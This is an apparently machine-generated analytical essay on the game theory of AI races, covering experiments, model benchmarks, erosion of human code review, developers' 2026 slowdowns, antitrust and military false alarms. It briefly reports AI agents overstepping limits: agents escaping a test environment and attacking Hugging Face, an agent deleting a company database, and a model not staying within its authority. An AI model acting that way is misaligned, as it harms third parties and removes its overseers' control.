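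Going fast is the best reply here for much the same reason as in the contractors' dilemma. That game assumes that a firm facing a fast rival will drop its checks if that pays, and these players dropped theirs without anyone working out the payoffs for them.

The harm from cutting a search short depends on what the player would have found by looking longer. Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, compared people who searched alone with people who searched under competition. He found that cutting the search short did the most damage in "wicked" environments, where rare events make a large difference. A short search is likely to miss such events. If an option turns out disastrously one time in 20, a player who samples it twice has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the disaster, compared with 64 per cent for a player who samples it 20 times.

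A hurried check in a contractor's office would have the same weakness. A manager who glances at each quote will notice a missing address, which happens every day, but learn little about the mistake that occurs once in a thousand quotes and costs more than all the rest. So a firm that shortens the check and sees few problems may conclude that *q* is low when the check is too short to show that.

These results apply more to the manager than to the executor. An AI executor can run hundreds of tests in the time a person needs for one, so a fast rival needn't reduce its search to almost nothing. The players also bore all the consequences of their bad choices, whereas an owner whose executor harms other people does not.

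### An AI race played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, is closer to the subject, although its race is about development speed. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in the race described at the beginning, where a Safe round adds 1 to a company's progress and an Unsafe round adds 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The prize was 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

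Players also earned a few points each round, and choosing Unsafe earned more than choosing Safe whatever the rival did. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

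The next table compares players who always choose Safe with players who always choose Unsafe. For example, two players who are always Safe each get half the prize plus nine points, or 59. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
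| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

Playing Unsafe earns more than playing Safe against a Safe rival until the maximum risk reaches 51.5 per cent, and against an Unsafe rival until it reaches 92.1 per cent. Between these thresholds the game is an assurance game, so the groups at 60 and 90 per cent were both playing one. The group at 10 per cent did not face a dilemma, because two Unsafe players earned slightly more than two Safe ones.

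By the reasoning used earlier for the contractors, a player in the assurance game with a 60 per cent risk should be Safe only if the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to be Safe. In the game with a 90 per cent risk, a 3 per cent chance is enough. But people chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance their prediction that the higher risk would make players more careful, and the data did not support it. They had also predicted that players who took bigger gambles in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often, but those players did not.

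The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that many players began with Unsafe. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two did, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

Part of the explanation may be that the thresholds compare only two simple strategies. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in every other round finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always Safe. With nine rounds and a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this player has a 10 per cent chance of a setback and otherwise wins the whole prize, averaging about 99 points instead of 59. Always being Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups when players can choose Unsafe just once.

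When the researchers added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent was for both players to start Safe and copy. Two players who did that would never choose Unsafe. A single early jump would not produce the observed rate either, because it involves only one Unsafe choice in nine, while people made about five.

The simulated population resembled the data only when players responded very weakly to payoffs. The pressure to copy successful strategies was 200 times weaker in the best-fitting version than in the reference version. This would mean that people's choices were mostly unrelated to the payoffs, which is plausible with £2 at stake.

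The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The analysis was exploratory, but this result held in every version of it. It fits an assurance game, in which copying the rival is the best reply, but it also fits people's tendency to reciprocate in many repeated games. The result can't show which player influenced the other, because each player's choice depends on everything both of them did before, and the paper warns against reading it as cause and effect.

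The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has much weaker support. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the version that left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just been Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Players who fall behind may well take more risks, as the model of Roussel and colleagues predicts, but this experiment adds little evidence that they do.

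The experiment also unrealistically limits setbacks to players who win or tie, so the loser bears no risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first. The copier finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points and no risk, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8. In a real race, a contractor whose executor sends out bad quotes pays for them whether or not it has more customers than its rival, so haste would also harm losing players.

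The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that a rival's carelessness predicts a person's next choice better than the size of that person's own risk does, at least when that risk is between 60 and 90 per cent. The contractors would take this as a reason to make slowness visible. Whether the finding applies to an AI executor depends on what the executor has been told to respond to and whether it calculates payoffs more carefully than people did.

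### What AI models choose

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 AI models play such games, using 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. An AI model wrote the scenarios, and each has the structure of one of six standard games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment.

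Each model played against itself. Overall, 61 per cent of choices gave the two sides the highest total payoff. The table gives this percentage for three of the models in the three games most relevant here.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| Assurance game | 57% | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 54% |

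Results varied far more between models than between games. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in an assurance game, so in theory it should be much easier there than in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both did worse in the assurance game. They may have disliked the risk of being the only one to hold back, which matters when the game is played once and the players can't communicate, but that risk should also have deterred them in the prisoner's dilemma.

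The wording of the task explains some of this. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the story, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the story and showed only the numbers, the models picked the equilibrium choice in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A contractor that tells its executor to avoid embarrassing the firm may therefore get different behaviour from one that gives it a table of weekly profits, even if the game is the same, and owners in a race have a strong incentive to provide the table.

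Cobben and colleagues also tested six of the models with institutions added to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best joint choices by 31 percentage points. Letting the players exchange messages or sign contracts helped less. In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because a model that had been told the other side would swerve often drove straight on, which is the best response in that game. Two contractors in such a game would be safer agreeing on which one waits than each promising to wait.

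The study does not show how a model behaves when it takes part in a live race, including whether it cuts its own checks when a rival is faster. The models were advising someone else, chose only once, and were not penalised for taking time to think. The study also leaves out the retaliation that can sustain restraint in repeated games. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

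Real rivals may also use different models. In pairings of different models, the share of best joint choices fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

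## Will firms keep human review when rivals' AI agents act without it?

Software companies already face the contractors' choice, because AI agents write code faster than people can check it. Traditionally, a colleague reads each proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the announcement.

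The company's total output of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that people looked at more than twice as many changes as before, but that the number going through without anyone looking rose about ninefold, even though nobody had abolished human review. About half of all pull requests got a person's approval with no comment. Other firms have dropped human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software firm StrongDM's instructions to its agents that humans "must not" review code.

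He and colleagues observed a company pursuing its own target rather than responding to a faster rival. Their study is therefore good evidence of what happens to checks when executors multiply the amount of work, but weaker evidence that competition caused the change.

### What is known about the payoffs

Dropping checks did little harm on the available measures. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than a new feature. These results suggest *q* is small for an ordinary change, perhaps because the AI reviewers catch much of what people used to. The researchers warn that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

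Reversal rates would also fail to reveal rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose a human review costs $50 in time and delay, and a bad mistake costs $100,000. Review then pays for itself if it catches one such mistake for every 2,000 changes. If the company stopped reviewing and each of those mistakes led to a reversal, the share of changes reversed would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. The deletion of PocketOS's database was a mistake of this kind. A firm could reasonably let agents merge routine changes unread while a person approves any command that can delete customer data.

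The gain from speed is harder to estimate. Customers rarely leave because a bug fix arrives a day later, so *w* and *x* are probably small for a single change. But a firm that ships twice as many features every month may pull ahead, which would make the contest more like a development race. This research did not measure revenue, and the company's spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. Review also seems to be taking longer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a vendor of software for tracking developers' work, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests but took 91 per cent longer to review them.

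Both *a* and *b* depend on who pays for a mistake. A firm bears much of the cost itself if its customers can sue it or leave. Insurance lowers *a* unless the premium depends on whether a person checks the work. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that AI companies have strong reasons to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. That argument applies to customers, but less to outsiders such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026 after escaping from a test environment.

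For routine work, *qa* looks low enough that firms will drop human review whatever their rivals do, and they may all be better off without it. The dilemma and the assurance game are more plausible where speed wins the customer and mistakes are expensive, as when agents make binding offers or change live systems. No study yet gives all five payoffs for any such market.

### Why AI developers paused in 2026

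AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. These decisions were about development speed, but agents acting without permission prompted most of them, so the decisions offer some evidence of how damaging companies think their own mistakes are. There are three possible explanations for the slowdowns.

| Explanation | Would the company slow if rivals did not? | What would end the pause? |
|---|---|---|
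| Its own mistakes cost too much | Yes | Better safeguards |
| It is in an assurance game | Only if it expected them to follow | A rival speeding up |
| It wants good publicity | Yes, if slowing is cheap | Loss of public attention |

At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei each favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Their remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as an assurance game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely support a pause that binds everyone and still intend to break one that does not. The remarks suggest that neither man thought his company should pause regardless of the others.

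In February Anthropic wrote a similar condition into its policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The leaders in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues behave the same way. They use a lead, when they have one, to be more cautious.

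The summer's pauses better fit the case where mistakes are costly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after one escaped its test environment. OpenAI did not wait for rivals to do the same. After less serious incidents of its own, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority.

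The interruption was short, however. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*. The company may have fixed the problem quickly, or it may have wanted to be seen doing something. A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might coordinate a pause with rivals. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the company was then so short of computing power that it had stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. A company in that position gives up less by training less, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

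The strongest evidence for the publicity explanation is the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing, for which it had already filed when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. But on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its security work is not far enough along by January. As the first explanation predicts, that condition concerns Anthropic's own safeguards and not its rivals' behaviour. However, smaller experiments continue and will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic is also one of the two leading developers, so it may simply be using up some of its lead.

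A rival's major release during the delay would be a good test of why Anthropic was waiting. If Anthropic restarted early, that would point to an assurance game. If it kept waiting, that would suggest that mistakes are costly or that its lead is comfortable. Publicity is easier to rule out as a motive, since it cannot explain delays that nobody outside the company would have heard about, but only an insider could identify those delays.

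### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. The letter can therefore raise *p*, the belief that the others will wait, which would help in an assurance game but not in a dilemma.

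*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would expose cheating sooner, and they might also keep false alarms from causing retaliation, because they could find out what happened first. But they do not punish a company that races, so on their own they do not reduce the temptation to race.

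Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore asked for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build its successor. Anthropic says it will not use a new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Such a wait resembles the contractors' promise to hold every quote for an hour. Testing a model during the wait does not set a laboratory back, because it could not have used the model for that work anyway. An evaluator can also check whether the model was in use on day ten far more easily than whether the tests were good. However, each laboratory's wait starts when its own model is ready, so the first to finish training is still the first to continue, and laboratories still have a reason to finish early.

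On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so comparing their figures could lead to false accusations against honest companies and miss dishonest ones. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

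### When one firm stays outside

All of these plans have to deal with firms that do not join. Suppose five contractors compete for urgent jobs worth a total of $10,000 a week. Fast firms share the urgent jobs equally, and if nobody is fast, all five firms share them equally. A fast firm loses $2,000 a week to its own mistakes, which do not hurt rivals. If all five are fast, each makes $10,000/5 − $2,000 = $0. If all five are slow, each makes $2,000, but any one of them could make $8,000 by speeding up alone.

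Suppose four firms agree to be slow and the fifth refuses. The outsider can serve only a share *z* of the urgent jobs, because its executor is weaker or some customers avoid it. The four split the rest. The table shows what one of the four makes in a week.

| Share of jobs the outsider can serve (*z*) | All four keep the agreement | Everyone races | One of the four breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
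| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each member gains 2 − 2*z* a week from the agreement, compared with a race. If the outsider can take every urgent job, the members lose all of that business and do no better than by racing. In general, an agreement among all but one of *N* firms benefits its members only if *qa* is larger than an equal share of the jobs the outsider can take.

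Breaking the agreement is always profitable here, so the agreement needs a penalty. The last column shows that the penalty can be smaller when the outsider is strong, because a firm that cheats has to share its gains with the outsider. The penalty must be at least 5 a week when *z* is 20 per cent and at least 3 when *z* is 100 per cent. A strong outsider therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but less valuable.

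The outsiders that matter most to AI developers are Chinese laboratories and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, protect models from theft and prevent rivals from training on American models' output, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. All three would reduce *z*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks *z* is already small, since two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. But he also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Measures that weaken an outsider give it less reason to join.

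Open-weight models are harder to deal with in this way because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says open-weight models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Protecting incumbents, and antitrust law

That threat leads critics to suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to burden its competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, quotes his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. He might be right about the incentive. In the model above, if compliance costs drove the fifth contractor out of business, the other four would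 each make 2.5 a week by staying slow, up from 2.

According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Rules that covered only the most advanced models would spare small firms most of the cost, but would leave more of the market to firms the rules don't cover. Both sides may be right, since the same rule can reduce the danger and raise the profits of the companies that asked for it.

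The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which Amodei suggests for the role, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A rival deciding whether to trust an evaluator's report would still want to know who can dismiss the evaluator.

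Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. An existing law that protects joint research offers only partial protection. Eight days after the heads of the leading laboratories backed a slower pace, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Players in an assurance game build trust by announcing that they will slow down if others do, but the complaint treats such announcements as evidence of a conspiracy.

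Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies made their own position harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed shared safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law already allows restraints that serve a legitimate joint project. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump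 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The law is meant to prevent agreements like one among carmakers in Europe that had worked together on reducing emissions. They agreed not to do better than the legal minimum, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common safety standard could similarly discourage extra care if companies treated it as a maximum. Amodei proposes that federal rules set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies be liable for the damage they cause even when they comply. This liability also raises *a* for both members and outsiders, if courts can reach them.

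### What has held since September

The companies have mostly kept the promises that each could carry out alone. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi in *AI #197*, so the two leading rivals have matched each other on monitoring, though perhaps not in the details. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

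Limits on pace have fared worse. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released new models. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest slowdown, but it does not bind other firms. Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

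Lawmakers have started to propose rules that would cover companies unwilling to slow down voluntarily. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and the FRONTIER Act, a revised bill in Congress that would set a federal minimum standard. On 2 December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws or real enforcement.

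## How do false alarms affect states that automate military responses?

A state that lets an AI executor respond to a warning of attack before anyone has checked it may start a war over a false alarm, which is far worse than the bad quote a contractor may send out if it drops its checks. But waiting can also do a state far more harm than it would a contractor, since an attack may destroy the weapons the state would have used to respond. Military executors compete on decision speed, although some of the models and policies below concern how quickly states acquire weapons or AI systems.

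### Striking out of fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows the other may be thinking the same, which is another reason to shoot first.

Schelling asked whether fear can feed on itself in this way when both sides reason carefully. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each state. A surprise attack on a state that is holding back is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Both states know there is a chance *P* that a state attacks without good reason, through an accident or a leader's madness. If its rival otherwise holds back, a state expects (1 − *P*) − *Ph* from holding back and (1 − *P*)*h* from striking,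 so holding back is better when *P* is below 1 − *h*.

With *h* = 0.5, a state strikes first if its rival's chance of attacking by mistake is above 50 per cent. If each state's chance is 20 per cent, neither strikes out of fear. If one state's chance rises to 51 per cent, its rival will strike first, and the riskier state can foresee this, so it attacks too. Fear of the other side's fear can't cause an attack on its own here, because either the chance of a mistaken attack is enough by itself to make one state strike, or both states can see that it isn't.

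The spiral returns when states rely on imperfect warning systems. Each state must decide how much evidence to require before it treats a signal as an attack. If it requires less, it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then requires less evidence too.

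Schelling showed that both states end up with warning systems that are too sensitive, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If they were equally likely to attack deliberately, had to use identical systems and valued peace above a successful surprise attack, they would do best with no warning systems. But an agreement to be less sensitive is hard to enforce because neither state can see what standard of evidence the other will act on, which in an AI executor may be one number in a settings file.

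### What an alarm proves

Suppose an attack is under way during 0.1 per cent of a sensor's checks. The sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet checks. In 100,000 checks, it would detect 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet checks. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

Now suppose that a second, equally accurate sensor checks before anyone responds, and that its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The two sensors would both sound an alarm in about 90 of the 100 attacks, but in only about 10 of the quiet checks. Two alarms therefore mean a 90 per cent chance of attack. If the second sensor is silent, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

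Checking a second sensor helps much less if the same fault can fool both. This might happen if both use the same satellite image or if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 9% |

A person who reviews the alarm also acts as a second sensor. In 1983 a Soviet computer warned of incoming American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, might lead a future officer to trust a more impressive system. He cites an experiment in which people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring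 task than people without one. Some followed the aid even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. If an officer accepts 90 per cent of a machine's false alarms, the last row of the table applies, and the review adds almost no protection.

The prior probability of an attack matters as much as the sensors do, and it depends on the rival's own alarms. If the rival has identical sensors and attacks whenever one of them goes off, its false alarms raise the chance that it is attacking from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. A single alarm on our side then means a 51 per cent chance of attack. If the rival waits for two independent alarms, its false alarms add only 0.01 percentage points, and a single alarm on our side still means a chance of less than 10 per cent. We can therefore wait for a second alarm more safely when the rival does the same.

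### When waiting costs less than a mistake

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra loss from answering a real attack late, and *M* the cost of answering a false alarm. Waiting risks *pD* and answering at once risks (1 − *p*)*M*, so a state should wait when

*pD* < (1 − *p*)*M*

When *p* is 9 per cent, waiting is better unless delay does more than about ten times as much harm as a mistake. When *p* is 51 per cent, the two harms count almost equally. The rule is slightly biased towards waiting because it ignores the one real attack in 20 that the second sensor misses.

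Whether a state can safely wait after an alarm depends largely on how much of its arsenal a first strike would destroy. Suppose an alarm means an 8.7% chance of a real attack, and a mistaken strike would bring a loss of 100. If the enemy could destroy all the state's missiles, responding late to a real attack might bring a loss of 2,000. The expected loss would then be 174 from waiting and 91 from responding at once. If most of the missiles were on submarines that the enemy couldn't find, the loss from a late response might be only 200. The expected loss from waiting would fall to 17, so the state could check again before responding.

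For this reason Schelling held that a balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing". Forces that can survive an attack are also less tempting to attack. In his model, cutting *h* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the danger a state will tolerate before striking from 50 to 80 per cent. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued more broadly that states cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm and when defence has the advantage over attack.

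AI could make forces less likely to survive a first strike. Horowitz describes how drones and pattern recognition might track mobile missile launchers, and how sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. He doubts that these would work well enough to make a first strike safe, since a launcher can move before the missile arrives and underwater sensors have limited power and communications. But a government that believes its rival can find its missiles, even mistakenly, will put a high value on *D* and may stop waiting.

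### Doubts about the rival's intentions

In Schelling's model, the two states know how likely each is to attack without reason. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead assumes that each government knows only its own payoffs. The model is about acquiring weapons, so it is closer to development speed than to decision speed, but the same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to put its forces on hair-trigger alert.

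Suppose that 1 per cent of governments would arm whatever their rival did, and that each percentage point of risk that a rival will arm persuades another 1.2 per cent to arm. The aggressive 1 per cent cause another 1.2 per cent to arm, which raises the risk to 2.2 per cent. That persuades still more governments, until all of them arm. If each point of risk persuaded only 0.5 per cent, the process would stop at 2 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström proved that under a condition of this kind, an arms race can be the only equilibrium even if aggressive governments are extremely rare.

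Talking can prevent this. In a simplified version of their model, the most aggressive governments and the peaceful ones both claim to be peaceful, while the moderately tough ones admit they are hawks because they mainly want to avoid misjudging what their rival will do. If aggressive governments are rare enough, these messages reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero. But Baliga and Sjöström note that talk cannot solve the problem if its source is an imperfect warning system, since a sincere promise not to attack does not prevent an unintended attack.

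Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separated two reasons to attack. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace, *F* the payoff from striking first, *S* the payoff from being struck first, and *W* the payoff when both strike. The predatory motive, *F* − *V*, is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival. The pre-emptive motive, *W* − *S*, is the gain from attacking a rival that is about to attack. When both sides know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium whenever *F* is no greater than *V*. When each has a slightly different estimate of the value of peace, two equally armed states can keep the peace only if

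(*F* − *V*) + (*W* − *S*) < 0

This is the risk-dominance test from the contractors' assurance game. Suppose *V* = 10, *F* = 8, *W* = 2 and *S* = −1. Neither state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, because *F* is less than *V*, but peace fails because the sum (*F* − *V*) + (*W* − *S*) is 1. If better-protected forces raised *S* to 1, the sum would be −1 and peace would hold.

More weapons can therefore make peace easier or harder to keep. They weaken the predatory motive by making war worse for the attacker, but they can strengthen the pre-emptive motive by making it worse to be the victim. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that extremely destructive weapons usually deter, while moderately destructive ones may lead to war. By the same reasoning, an AI executor that makes surprise attacks more effective raises *F* and lowers *S*, strengthening both motives. One that intercepts incoming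 missiles does the opposite, unless it works so well that its owner no longer fears retaliation.

### Which responses to automate

A government can make some responses at once and delay others. If an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, acting at once is worthwhile only if responding to a false alarm would do less than about a tenth as much harm as delaying the response to a real attack. Disconnecting a server that seems to be under attack easily meets this condition, because a false alarm may waste an hour's work, while a real intruder may copy the whole database in that time.

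Hacking back is usually a poor candidate for automation. The attacker may be working through somebody else's computer, so a mistake could harm a third country, and a punishment is nearly as effective a week later. There may also be no government to punish. For example, a state could have mistaken the escaped OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face for a government operation.

It is harder to judge whether to automate battlefield defences. An interceptor has to launch within seconds, and a mistake often wastes only the interceptor. But Horowitz notes that in 2003 operators of American Patriot missile batteries wrongly trusted the system to tell friend from foe, and it fired on friendly forces. The harm from a mistake depends on what else is in the sky, so a commander could let an executor fire alone where there are no friendly aircraft and require a person's approval elsewhere.

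Automating conventional weapons can also affect nuclear forces. Horowitz explains that a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to use them. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model that isn't about AI, conventional forces affect both the risk of nuclear war and the balance of power.

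### Military policy on speed and human judgement

In a January 2026 memo, the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. The memo calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing and evaluation now count as operational risks.

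Most of the memo concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which is closer to development speed than to response speed. Being years behind a rival could be worse than using an imperfect planning tool. But one of the memo's seven main projects develops AI agents for managing battles, including steps that lead up to a strike. An army using such agents needs to know how often they mistake a harmless signal for an attack, which it learns mainly through testing. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate *p* or use the general claim that slowness is riskier to decide whether a particular response should wait.

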